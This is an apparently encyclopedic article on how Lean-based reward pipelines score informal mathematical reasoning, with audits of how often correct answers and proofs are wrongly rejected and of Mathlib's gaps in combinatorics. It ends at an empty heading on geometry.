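# Correct informal mathematical reasoning rejected by Lean-based reward pipelines

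## How a Lean-based reward judges an informal argument

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores a language model's responses and the model is trained on the scores. The program can run tests on code, or compare the final answer to a school mathematics problem with a stored one. Informal proofs, which mathematicians write in ordinary language and notation, are harder to score because they don't end in a number that a program can check, and a careful reader may need hours to judge one. Some research groups have therefore based the reward on Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Another model translates the informal work, or only its final answer, into Lean, and the response is rewarded if Lean accepts a proof.

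A correct argument can fail the Lean check because Lean's library lacks a definition, the translator writes broken code, or the proof search runs out of time. The response then typically receives no more reward than a wrong one. How often this happens, and whether it pushes models toward arguments that are easy to formalize, are empirical questions whose answers depend a good deal on how the particular reward works.

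### From a score to a change in the model

The policy is the model in training, and a rollout is one response sampled from it. At each step the policy produces several rollouts for a problem, the reward program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, says formal verifiers are appealing as a reward because their feedback is binary, automatic and deterministic.

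A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, compute its central quantity, the advantage, by taking a rollout's distance from the group's average reward and dividing it by the spread of the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}, \qquad \mu = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_G}{G}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(r_1-\mu)^2 + \dots + (r_G-\mu)^2}{G}} .$$

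Here $G$ is the number of rollouts for the problem (eight in the experiments), $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes the tokens of rollout $i$ more likely if the advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect when $A_i$ is larger in magnitude.

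Because the formula compares rollouts with each other, a wrongly rejected rollout gets a negative advantage if others in its group are accepted. Suppose six proofs in a group of eight are correct and the pipeline accepts only two of those six. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two accepted proofs get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six, four of which are correct, get about −0.58. If the pipeline rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

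### Lean, its library and the models around it

Lean is a programming language in which theorems are types and proofs are terms of those types. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) illustrates this with a real number $\rho$, which has the type $\mathbb{R}$, and a proof of $\rho<1$, which has the type $\rho<1$. A small program called the kernel checks a proof by checking that the term has the type it should have.

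People seldom write such terms by hand. Instead, they write tactics, which are commands that act on the current goal. *PROOFBRIDGE* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) compares a tactic to the phrase "suffices to show" in ordinary mathematics, because it replaces a goal with simpler ones. The proof is finished when no goals remain. Lean builds the term in the background and passes it to the kernel.

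Most formal proofs also rely heavily on Mathlib, the main community library of definitions and proved theorems, which a Lean author cites much as one would cite a textbook. By Tan's account it holds hundreds of thousands of theorems, but an argument about an object that Mathlib does not define cannot be formalized until somebody defines that object. This can take a long time. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a frontier result of the mathematician Peter Scholze, a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean.

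A reward pipeline has to do this work in seconds or minutes, without people. It uses a formalizer, a model that translates informal mathematics into Lean (autoformalization). The formalizer may translate the statement alone or the statement together with its proof. Many pipelines also use a prover, a model or search program that looks for a proof of a Lean statement. The three designs below differ mainly in how much of the policy's own argument they pass to Lean.

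### Design (a): the final answer becomes a theorem

In JURY-RL, for example, the policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and a parser extracts their final answers. The most frequent answer becomes the candidate. A formalizer then writes up to eight versions of a Lean statement that combines the problem with this answer. A second model compares the versions with the original wording and selects one that it judges faithful. A prover makes up to 16 independent attempts to prove the selected statement. If one succeeds, every solution with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

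The prover finds its own proof of the formal statement, and Lean checks that proof. Lean never receives the policy's argument, so an elegant solution and a lucky guess with the same answer earn the same reward. The argument's wording and method can affect the reward only by changing the answer.

Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, applied fixed paraphrase rules to undergraduate and Olympiad problems. They found that rewording a problem changed the outcome mostly at the step where the formalizer writes Lean code. In design (a), such a failure affects every rollout with the same candidate answer, so it biases the reward between problems and topics but not between ways of solving the same problem.

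The designer chooses what reward to give when proof search fails. Chen and colleagues decided against giving every rollout zero, because all advantages would vanish. Instead, they slightly penalize the most frequent answer and redistribute reward among the remaining answers according to their popularity. In their worked example, four rollouts support the most frequent answer, three support a second answer and one supports a third, and the rewards are −0.025, +0.108 and −0.225 respectively. (The example uses a penalty weight of 0.1, while the experiments use 0.01.) This is sensible when the most frequent answer is wrong. But if that answer was right and only the formalization failed, the update moves the policy toward a wrong answer that three rollouts happened to share.

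### Design (b): the whole proof goes into Lean

Here the formalizer receives the theorem and the policy's proof together and writes a Lean version of both, which Lean compiles. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, list what has to hold for the translation to count as equivalent to the original:

- Lean accepts the code (type correctness).
- The proof contains no placeholder such as `sorry`, which lets an unproved claim through with a warning (completeness).
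- The formal theorem states exactly what the informal one states (semantic correctness).
- The formal proof follows the strategy of the informal one (faithfulness).

Lean certifies type correctness and completeness. Checking semantic correctness and faithfulness requires a judge, in practice usually another language model, to compare the formal text with the informal one.

AIProver trains its formalizer with a graded reward. Lean code that fails to type-check earns 0.05, an incomplete proof earns 0.15 to 0.50 depending on how well its theorem matches the original, and a full solution earns more than 0.90. A complete proof of the wrong theorem earns 0.30, so it scores higher than a faithful translation with one broken line. The score does not measure faithfulness to the argument, because the team found no reliable check for it. To train a model that writes informal proofs instead, one would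 keep the formalizer fixed and apply the same kind of checks to its translation of each proof.

The wording of an informal argument can then directly affect the result. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, gave seven models the same theorems and proofs in five styles, the original and four paraphrases. They counted a translation as fully correct if it compiled and a language-model judge accepted both statement and proof. On 244 competition problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 1.2% on the original wording and 12.7% on one paraphrase. A version of ProofBridge scored 21.3% on the original and 17.6% on both that paraphrase and another. These scores use one output per input, so some of the variation is sampling noise. With eight outputs per input, style still had a small but consistent effect on ProofBridge and a second specialized system.

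The proof method can also affect the verdict, because a formalizer that follows the argument needs library support for each step the author chose. This matters less when the formalizer follows the argument loosely. Many formalizers drift toward a proof of their own and repair flawed steps without flagging them, so some awkward but correct proofs pass, as do some incorrect ones.

### Design (c): every step has a formal partner

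In the third design, whoever writes the proof supplies formal material along with the prose. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write numbered proofs, without seeing any Lean output, in which each sentence comes with the Lean step that carries it out. Lean then compiles the proof. Steps before the first failure are labeled correct, and the failing step and everything after it are labeled incorrect. Because a step can fail even when its mathematics is right, another model reads the error message and gets one attempt to repair the step if the problem is only syntax. The labels are used to train a separate verifier that reads only prose, so Lean affects the reward indirectly.

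Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a more direct version in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*. They first asked a model with 7 billion parameters to write Lean next to its reasoning, but few of the scripts compiled, and those that did relied on generic tactics and matched the prose badly. So they instead required each step to list only the earlier steps it depends on (fewer than five), the rule it applies and its conclusion in formal notation. A formal tool then checks whether the conclusion follows. The reward is 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but any step fails, even when the solution is sound, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

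Lean, or whichever tool is used, checks only the formal half. The phrasing of the prose may not affect the score at all, but the choice of steps affects it greatly, because the automation can prove a step only if it is small enough and of the right kind. The formal half may also omit parts of the argument, so a fully verified chain can still contain a gap. The evidence for this reward comes from synthetic logic puzzles, which usually need only light automation and are far from research mathematics.

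Even in simple logic, a benchmark and Lean can differ on what counts as false. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) proposes translating a policy's reasoning into Lean tactics and rewarding each step according to the kernel's verdict. In a trial on 187 questions, Lean's verdict matched 99.0% of the "true" answers but only 36.6% of the "false" ones. The reasoning was correct by the benchmark's rules, which treat whatever does not follow from the premises as false, but Lean's classical logic requires a proof of the negation.

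### What acceptance proves and failure does not

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, even if the program that produced the proof is unreliable. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026), a formalization in combinatorics, explains that an erroneous input to its tools cannot produce a false theorem and that a failed tactic only leaves the proof incomplete. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) makes the same point about search programs in algebra, which may miss a result but cannot make the kernel accept a false one. This guarantee covers only the formal statement. If that statement is flawed, a verified proof of it is mathematically meaningless, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) points out.

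A prover's failure to find a proof does not show that the statement is false. If the prover stops after sixteen attempts, the statement may be false, it may be true but depend on a lemma that Mathlib lacks, or a seventeenth attempt might have worked. The recorded result is the same in each case. Only a proof of the negation would establish that the formal statement is false, and even then the error could be in the translation. JURY-RL therefore treats a failure as inconclusive, but training requires a numerical reward, and any value assigned to inconclusive results treats some correct work as if it were wrong.

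Compiler errors in designs (b) and (c) give more detail because they show which line failed, but a failure in the code may not be an error in the mathematics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use a language model, which makes errors of its own, to sort first failures into ten classes. Six classes cover mathematical faults, and four cover formalization-side failures, which are rejections caused by the Lean encoding, the library or the prover. Typical formalization-side failures include a rewrite in the wrong direction and automation that cannot close a goal.

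### Two kinds of error, and what "correct" means

A false negative is correct work that the pipeline rejects, and a false positive is incorrect work that it accepts. The false-negative rate is the share of correct work rejected, and recall is one minus that rate. Some false negatives happen by chance, and another run of the same pipeline might accept the work. A systematic false negative depends on a property of the response, such as its topic or style, and recurs in other responses with that property.

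These quantities mean little without a fixed standard of correctness, and the literature uses at least three: the final answer is right, an expert would give the proof full marks, or every step is justified. These standards can differ widely. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, formally checked chains of reasoning that ended in the right answer and found 39.3% of the steps formally disproved, against 52.4% in chains with wrong answers. (A disproof of a translated step may reflect a bad translation, so the first figure probably overstates the share of real errors.) Rejecting a chain with a right answer and one bad step is a false negative by the answer standard but correct by the step standard. Design (a) rewards a right answer even when the argument is worthless, which is a false positive by the step standard but no error by the answer standard.

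Most borderline cases involve steps that are true but unexplained. LeanPRM can count such a step as wrong, while ProcessBench, a benchmark with human labels, does so only if the missing justification affects the validity of the solution. Human graders also accept routine omissions, but they disagree about what is routine. Two audits of the same pipeline could therefore report quite different false-negative rates even if Lean behaved the same way in both.

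### One correct proof, stage by stage

One example is this proof that 3 divides $n^3-n$ for every natural number $n$: "We have $n^3-n=(n-1)n(n+1)$. Among three consecutive integers one is a multiple of 3, so the product is too." The proof is correct by all of the standards above. The table gives its pass rate at each stage of design (b). These rates are invented, and each is conditional on the proof having passed all earlier stages.

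| Stage | Invented pass rate | Share still alive |
|---|---:|---:|
| The formal statement compiles | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A checker accepts the statement as faithful | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The factorization compiles | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The step about consecutive integers compiles | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| The assembled proof is complete within the time limit | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| A judge accepts it as the same argument | 0.95 | 0.60 |

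The product is about 0.60, so the pipeline rejects about 40% of the copies of a correct two-line argument, even though no single stage loses more than one proof in five.

The numbers are made up, but the weak spots are realistic. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so $0-1=0$. If the formalizer chose natural numbers instead of integers, the usual tactic for polynomial identities fails on the factorization. A human reader would accept the remark about consecutive integers without proof, but in Lean somebody has to find the right lemma or split the claim into cases.

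Repeating the pipeline helps when failures are random. Four independent runs would let about 97% of the copies through, though a wrong proof would also get four chances to pass. But if the formalizer uses natural numbers every time and the prover never finds a way around them, the fourth run fails like the first. Longer proofs are also less likely to pass. A proof with thirty steps, each with a 98% chance of compiling, compiles in full only about 55% of the time.

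If the policy had instead split the claim by the remainder of $n$ on division by 3 and multiplied out each case, Lean would have had little more than calculation to check. With the two middle stages, where the argument itself compiles, at 0.95 each and the rest of the table unchanged, the share accepted would rise from 60% to 75%. Both proofs are correct and differ only in proof style, the kind of argument used for a given problem, but GRPO would on average push the policy toward the calculation.

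## Audits: how often correct work is rejected

The pass rates in that example were invented. Measuring a real false-negative rate requires running correct work through a Lean pipeline and counting the rejections. Three research groups have published figures that come close to this: one for final answers, one for proofs that a model wrote together with its own Lean code, and one for student proofs in a university course. The rates run from about 12% to somewhere above 30%, but the groups used "correct" in different senses, and one of the rates has to be calculated from numbers published for another purpose.

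### Right answers that Lean does not confirm

Final answers are the easiest work to audit, because a benchmark already includes the right ones. Chen and colleagues measured the verifier in JURY-RL, a design (a) pipeline, on its training problems and compared it with a 72-billion-parameter language model acting as judge. The Lean pipeline had a recall of 88.0% and the judge 96.1%, so Lean failed to confirm 12% of the right answers and the judge 3.9%. Lean had higher precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, at 84.5% against the judge's 75.9%.

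By these figures, for every 100 right answers, the Lean pipeline accepts 88 of them along with about 16 wrong ones, while the judge accepts 96 along with about 31 wrong ones. Most of the wrong answers the Lean pipeline accepts come from Lean statements that do not match the original problem.

Recall rose from about 30% with one proof attempt to nearly 90% with 16. If every right answer had the same independent 30% chance of being confirmed at each attempt, 16 attempts would confirm 99.7% of them. The shortfall suggests that much of the remaining loss is systematic, with some problems having a far lower chance than others and some probably having none.

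Recall also rose with more attempts in a separate test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It was 87.6% with 16 attempts, 89.1% with 32 and 91.1% with 64, while the running time doubled from 324 to 656 seconds. The increase from 16 to 64 attempts recovered about 17 of the roughly 62 right answers that the pipeline had missed. The language-model judge's recall was 87.2%, so it had no advantage on this set. The published accuracy equals the recall in every row, which suggests that the test contained only right answers and so could not measure false positives.

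On MATH-500, the formalizer produced a Lean statement that type-checked for 477 of the 500 problems. The prover had nothing to attempt for the other 23, so more proof search could not have helped. Those 23 make up more than a third of the problems missed at 16 attempts and about half of those missed at 64. The model that checks statements for faithfulness also rejected about 5% of the faithful ones, although the prover can still try another statement when a problem has several candidates.

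The first stage was much weaker on material from outside the training distribution. It succeeded on 97.1% of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems commonly used for formalizers, but on only 74.2% of Putnam competition problems, 71.5% of ProofNet (undergraduate textbook exercises) and 66.7% of the 2025 AIME (an American school competition). Recall on the AIME problems therefore could not exceed two thirds, however good the prover was. Chen and colleagues call these failures conservative because they never lead to a reward for a wrong answer. That is fair with regard to precision, but correct answers to those problems still go unconfirmed.

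A weaker formalizer can make the loss far larger. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also used MATH-500, with a 7-billion-parameter formalizer, and obtained a Lean proof of at least one sampled answer for only 28% of the problems. The most frequent sampled answer was right for 91% of the problems. The right answer was therefore sampled for at least 91% of the problems and proved for at most 28%, so recall was at most 31%.

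Bourigault and colleagues read the proofs by hand and found that only about 43% were faithful to the problem. The rest proved something true but irrelevant, or a triviality of the form $X = X$. On the same benchmark, a formalizer specialized for work with provers raised coverage from 28% to 79%, so a false-negative rate quoted for "Lean" without naming the formalizer omits most of what determines it.

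The proved answer with the most support was also less reliable when proofs covered few of the sampled answers. It was right only 20% of the time, compared with 96% when proofs covered most of them. At low coverage, a pipeline that rewarded any proved answer would therefore often reward a wrong answer and reject the right one on the same problem. JURY-RL avoids some of this by sending only the most frequent answer to Lean.

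### Proofs that come with their own Lean code

Design (c) requires more from Lean because each step has to compile. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues needed reliable labels for their LeanPRM corpus of model-written proofs. Their main concern was whether the steps labeled "incorrect" really were incorrect, and many were not.

In one short proof from the corpus, the model shows that $2t \le 1+t^2$ for every real $t$ by expanding $(t-1)^2 \ge 0$ to $t^2-2t+1 \ge 0$ and rearranging. Lean accepts all four steps, but two small changes to the Lean code, made up here for illustration, would have caused it to reject the proof even with the prose unchanged.

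One mistake is a rewrite in the wrong direction. Lean's rewrite tactic replaces one side of an equation with the other. The proof uses $(t-1)^2 = t^2-2t+1$ to expand the square in $(t-1)^2 \ge 0$. If the model reverses the equation, Lean searches the inequality for the expanded form, finds only the square, and reports an error.

Correct reasoning can also be rejected when the model misuses automation. The tactic `linarith` proves inequalities that follow from known facts by linear arithmetic. It treats $t^2$ as unrelated to $t$, so it fails if the model calls it without first supplying the fact about the square. A human reader would complete the square mentally and accept the step.

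The pool contains a real example of a misapplied theorem. The claim is that $2^d-1$ divides $2^n-1$ whenever $d$ divides $n$, and the proof correctly uses the general fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$. The Lean line cites the corresponding lemma in a form that the installed version of Mathlib does not accept. Compilation stops there, and the pipeline marks this step and the two after it as incorrect. A fourth formalization-side class covers cases that fit none of the others.

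Better Lean code cannot fix a genuine mathematical error. For example, one proof had to find, for every bound $N$, a number $n$ larger than $N$ with a certain property, and it proposed $n=1$.

The team ran two audits with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, without showing it the pipeline's labels. In one, it read whole proofs and named the first incorrect or unjustified step, if any. It returned a usable answer for 99 of 100 proofs. It found an error in 1 of the 52 proofs that the pipeline had labeled correct and in 27 of the 47 labeled incorrect. It found no error in the other 20 proofs labeled incorrect.

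In the other audit, the judge assessed individual steps that the pipeline had flagged as the first failure, 30 from each of six classes. It had to assume that the earlier steps were right and decide whether the flagged step was true and justified well enough for a strong grader. The last column of the table is derived by multiplying the share of steps judged sound in each class by that class's share of all rejected proofs.

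| Class of the first failure | Judged sound | Share of rejected proofs | Rejections at a sound step (derived) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong rewrite direction | 28 of 30 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Other formalization-side failure | 26 of 30 | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Misused automation | 23 of 30 | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | 21.3% | 9.2% |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 | 11.3% | 4.9% |
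| Everything else | no audit | 32.6% | unknown |

The last column adds up to 43%. The true share could be higher, because this total includes no sound steps from the remaining third of the rejections. If that third resembles the two mathematical classes in the audit, the total is about 57%.

The whole-proof audit gives 20 out of 47, which is also 43%, but the match with the floor is a coincidence. A better comparison is with the 57% of flagged steps. One would expect the whole-proof figure to be lower, because a sound step can belong to a proof that goes wrong somewhere else.

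About a third of the sound steps in the table fall in classes that are supposed to contain mathematical errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that most of these are correct steps whose Lean code failed for formal reasons and that the sorting model put in the wrong class. The team removed every proof whose first failure was in a formalization-side class, but this filter misses proofs whose first failure was misclassified. Reward designers who use a model to sort error messages, so that formalization-side failures aren't penalized, should expect some correct steps to be penalized for the same reason.

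The corpus counts allow a rough estimate of the false-negative rate, which the team did not publish. Before the removal there were 13,007 proofs, of which the pipeline accepted 6,370 and rejected 6,637. If a share $s$ of the rejected proofs was in fact correct, then

$$\text{false-negative rate} = \frac{6637\,s}{6370 + 6637\,s}.$$

With $s = 20/47$, the rate is about 31%. Treating every proof with a sound flagged step as correct raises $s$ to 0.57 and the rate to about 37%. Because the sample is only 47, sampling error alone could put $s$ between roughly 0.30 and 0.57, and the rate between 24% and 37%.

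The 31% estimate is uncertain for other reasons too. The sample was stratified, so its mix of proofs may not match the pool's. The judge was a single model from the same developer as the models that wrote the proofs, and when it found no error, it may have missed one. One proof in LeanPRM's benchmark, about sums of quadratics, establishes an inequality, defines one more symbol and stops before reaching its conclusion. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, accepted all nineteen steps. Missed errors of this kind make the estimate too high.

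The pipeline rejected fewer correct proofs than it otherwise would have because it had already repaired pure syntax errors once and discarded proofs whose prose and Lean code disagreed. However, the model wrote its Lean in one attempt without feedback, which is a harsher test than most reward pipelines use.

### Student proofs in a linear algebra course

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets students write proofs in ordinary language and checks them with Lean in the background. The system splits a proof into minimal inferences, turns each into a small Lean lemma, and tries to prove the lemmas one by one, retrying when the code does not compile. If it proves them all, it tries to combine them into a proof of the theorem. In a classroom study of the system, human experts supplied the standard of correctness. Two researchers who knew the course judged the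 proofs from 23 student sessions, and the instructor settled disagreements on the sessions that both had judged.

The students submitted 137 proofs, and the experts considered 56 of them fully correct. LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 as containing an error and another four as incomplete, so it rejected 15, or 27%. With so few proofs, the rejection rate is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 40%.

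At the level of single steps the system looks much better. Among 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully, it rejected 40, or 3.9%. The 137 proofs had 1,159 steps in all, about 8.5 each. If steps failed independently, the chance that at least one step fails in a correct proof would be

$$1-(1-0.039)^{8.5} \approx 0.29,$$

or about 16 of the 56 proofs. The system marked 11 as wrong. The difference is within sampling error, but there is also a plausible reason for it: failures may cluster, so that one proof absorbs several of them. Correct proofs may also be shorter than average. Either way, a step error rate that sounds negligible costs about a fifth of the correct proofs at this length.

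Guo and colleagues traced some of the wrong rejections to valid steps that the prover could not prove, because the student had taken an unusual route or had stated something true that no expected solution needed. The prover used fast and fairly weak models, and the team had given it a library of small lemmas built around the expected solutions. Steps outside that library often failed. These false negatives are systematic, so the next student who chose the same method would also be wrongly rejected.

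The other cause was missing type declarations. A student who writes $P = U\Sigma V$ in a problem about singular value decomposition assumes the letters are matrices of suitable sizes. Lean requires a type for each variable, and the formalizer sometimes declared these letters as arbitrary real numbers. These errors probably explain some of the clustering, because a wrong type can invalidate the formalization of every later step that uses the same matrix.

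The experts judged steps against the course rubric and could mark a valid step incorrect because of its level of detail, so "correct" here is narrower than "mathematically valid". If LeanSide rejected such a step, it is not among the 40. The system also called a proof incomplete, even if Lean had accepted it, when the prover had to fill in more than two rubric items to complete it. Some of the four "incomplete" verdicts may come from this rule rather than from a failure in Lean.

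The team had also tested the lemma library on full-credit exam proofs and added lemmas wherever the prover failed. A pipeline used on new problems would not have this preparation.

Resubmissions may push the rate up, because a wrongly rejected proof could be counted twice. The students were good at spotting wrong verdicts and agreed with the experts on 99% of the inaccurate feedback. Some then resubmitted the same proof or added detail to help the prover. Adding detail for that reason is a mild version of what a model might learn from the reward. But the students could also decide that the system was wrong and leave their proof alone, which a policy in training cannot do.

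### Other tests on proofs of known quality

The same Berkeley group's earlier tutor provides a cleaner sample, though it used much weaker technology. In *LeanTutor*, Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote plain-language versions of 150 working Lean proofs of elementary facts about the natural numbers, such as $a+b=b+a$. The proofs were therefore certain to be correct and expressible in Lean. When a small OpenAI model from 2024 translated whole proofs back into Lean, with one attempt each, 28 of the 150 compiled. With a reference solution in the prompt, 50 did. At least two thirds of the correct proofs would have failed, although nothing was missing from the library.

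Nobody would build a reward on that model today, so the rates are only of historical interest, but one finding may still apply. When the translator had the reference solution, it relied heavily on it and got right only 32% of the steps that required something the reference did not contain. Patel and colleagues thus saw the pattern that later appeared in LeanSide, where a correct proof fares worse when it departs from the solution the designers had in mind.

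Other researchers have responded to these problems by no longer treating Lean's result as the final verdict. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 350 Olympiad and 200 university-level problems with proofs whose first error, if any, experts had verified. Their system breaks each proof into small transitions, picks out suspicious ones, and translates the claim behind each into Lean. It scores how well the Lean statement preserves the claim's premises and conclusion, and uses Lean's result as evidence only if the score is high enough. Each check can end as passed, refuted or inconclusive, so a failed proof search need not count against the original proof.

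The system gave the right verdict on 81.4% of the Olympiad set and 84.5% of the university set, where the right verdict was "correct" for a valid proof and the step containing the error for a flawed one. The same kind of language model judging alone scored 72.3% and 75.0%, which suggests that Lean can help a model judge that is free to ignore Lean's output. The scores don't give a false-negative rate, because they combine accepted valid proofs with correctly located errors. Even if they did, that rate would not apply to a pipeline that rejects whatever Lean fails to prove, the design Wang and colleagues set out to avoid.

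### Why the rates do not average

Combining 12%, 27% and 31% into a typical loss of about a quarter would produce a figure with no clear meaning, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Source | Work under review | Who decides what is correct | Help for the pipeline | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Chen and colleagues | Final answers | Stored answers | Up to 8 translations and 16 proof attempts | 12% |
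| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Proofs by a model, with its own Lean code | One language model | One syntax repair | about 31% (derived) |
| Guo and colleagues | Student proofs | Experts with a course rubric | Retries and a library of prepared lemmas | 27% |

The 12% rate is for final answers, which the prover can justify with any argument. The 31% rate depends on how well a model writes Lean without feedback, and the 27% rate depends partly on how well the designers anticipated their students' work. Each pipeline's rate would change by an unknown amount on another row's task. For instance, JURY-RL's verifier has no published recall on proofs.

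The choice of problems matters at least as much. Nearly all of the final LeanPRM corpus comes from two collections. The pipeline accepted 4,787 of the 5,071 proofs from Lean-Workbook, but only 1,334 of the 5,312 from NuminaMath, whose statements the team had selected for difficulty. If, for illustration, 40% of the rejected proofs in each collection were correct, the false-negative rate would be about 2% for Lean-Workbook and 54% for NuminaMath. The audits did not report soundness by collection, so the true contrast could be smaller or larger. But with acceptance rates this far apart, a different mix of problems could change the average substantially even if Lean, the translator and the prover stayed the same.

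## Library and benchmark studies: geometry and combinatorics

The mix of problems matters so much partly because Mathlib covers some subjects far better than others. In June 2026 it had about 2.1 million lines, according to *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, a talk by a Meta researcher. The speaker said Mathlib was strong in algebra but had large gaps in differential geometry, and concluded that most current research cannot be formalized without a prohibitive amount of preparatory work. Olympiad geometry and combinatorics need hardly any of that advanced theory, yet provers have long done worse on them than on algebra and number theory.

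### Three kinds of gap

The most basic problem is that Lean has no definition for some objects. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, had six systems translate all 1,966 exercises of a standard graduate algebra textbook into Lean statements. For 60 exercises, none of the six produced a statement that type-checked. Most of the 60 come from the advanced chapters, and Lee and colleagues trace the failures to definitions that Mathlib lacks. In place of these definitions, the systems make up names that don't exist. Some ideas are also awkward to define at all, such as straightedge-and-compass construction, which the exercises on the regular 17-gon require.

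Sixty exercises are only 3% of the book, but output that type-checks can still be unfaithful to the exercise. A language-model judge rated just 51% of the best system's output as fully faithful.

In other cases Mathlib defines the object but lacks routine facts about it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MathlibLemma*, call facts that mathematicians use without comment folklore lemmas. They used language models to search Mathlib files for missing ones and collected 4,028 statements that type-check. Seven model configurations together proved 37% of them, and none proved more than about 19% alone. The team checked a sample of the unproved statements and found that 78% were mathematically sound. A step that an informal proof covers with "clearly" can therefore become a small theorem that the prover fails to prove, although stronger provers would fail less often.

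The library may also contain the right fact in a form that does not fit the argument, such as a special case, a version that uses a different notion of angle, or a lemma under a new name. One of Lee and colleagues' systems, a coding agent, still failed on 89 exercises after repeated compiler feedback. Many of those failures occurred because Mathlib had renamed lemmas or reorganized definitions since the model's training. A prover that can search the current library may avoid this problem, but a formalizer that relies on memory will probably repeat the same outdated name in every rollout.

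More computing time can help when a lemma is missing or a result is stated in an awkward form, because the prover can derive what it needs. It doesn't help when a definition is missing, unless the system is allowed to write new definitions, and then somebody has to check that they capture the intended concepts.

### Combinatorics: new definitions for every problem

Until 2025, provers had few combinatorics problems to work on. *CombiBench* (2025) counted none in miniF2F or ProofNet and 29 in PutnamBench (4.4% of its problems). It says combinatorics is difficult because Mathlib has few results that apply, many problems introduce their own concepts, and a short informal statement can be very different from its Lean version. The benchmark has 100 problems with hand-written Lean statements, from middle school to university level. It includes all the combinatorics problems of the International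 Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) since 2000 except one that depends on a picture.

Lean users had discussed the same question two months earlier. *Do AI Models Struggle with Combinatorics?* (Chang, 2025) asked why AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, had failed on exactly the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO. Kevin Buzzard replied that a number theory question usually has one natural statement in Lean, while a puzzle about a frog crossing a board with hidden bombs requires design decisions, and a poor choice can make the proof much harder to formalize. He added that Mathlib's theorems about common divisors help with number theory, but the whole library might be useless for the frog puzzle.

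David Wärn compared two problems from that year. In the algebra problem, every intermediate step is a relation between expressions in $x$, $y$ and $f$, so the search is narrow even though people find the problem very hard. In the combinatorics problem, the solver has to invent a notion of "state" and show that a sequence moves through only finitely many states, so a prover would have to search through definitions as well as proofs. Joseph Myers, who has proposed conventions for stating olympiad problems in Lean, thought that AlphaProof's format added to the difficulty because it required the whole problem to be in a single statement without auxiliary definitions.

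A standard tiling proof shows what these choices involve. Remove two opposite corners from a chessboard. Dominoes cannot cover the rest, because each domino covers one black and one white square, while the board now has 30 squares of one color and 32 of the other. Before Lean can express the claim that each domino covers one square of each color, somebody has to define:

- the board, as a set of 62 pairs of coordinates
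- a domino, as two cells that share an edge
- a tiling, as a set of dominoes that do not overlap and together cover the board exactly
- the color of a cell, as the parity of the sum of its coordinates

The proof then needs three lemmas: neighboring cells have opposite colors, a tiling by n dominoes covers n black cells and n white cells, and the board has 30 cells of one color and 32 of the other. Mathlib already has the theory they need, namely finite sets, parity and a formula for the size of a disjoint union.

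The definition of a tiling affects how much work the formalization takes. If a tiling is a set of dominoes, the formalizer has to add up the colors over all of them. If it is a function that sends each cell to the other cell of its domino, the function already matches black cells with white ones, so the two colors must be equally common and no sum is needed. The informal proof reads the same either way and gives no indication of which definition will be easier to use.

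The best model in the first tests of CombiBench solved 7 of the 100 problems. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reached 10 with openly available models that had to find the answer themselves when a problem asked for one. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) solved 48% in December 2025, up from 39% for its predecessor, and the version of *CombiBench* published at a 2026 conference still lists 48% as the best result. This rise within a year probably owes far more to better provers than to a better library.

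The remaining 52% is hard to interpret. ByteDance's team warned of significant formalization issues in the benchmark, so some unsolved statements may be wrong. The problems also vary widely in difficulty. *VERITAS* (2026) used a small model to solve 17 of the 55 problems that ask only for a proof, and most of those 17 were exercises from one textbook. *LEAP* (2026), an agent framework for Lean, solved all the algebra and number theory problems in a set of olympiad problems. In combinatorics, it solved every problem in the easier half of the set but only 25% of those in the harder half. Current provers therefore seem to manage basic combinatorics but struggle with problems that need an invented concept or a long argument.

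### Geometry: what the diagram leaves unsaid
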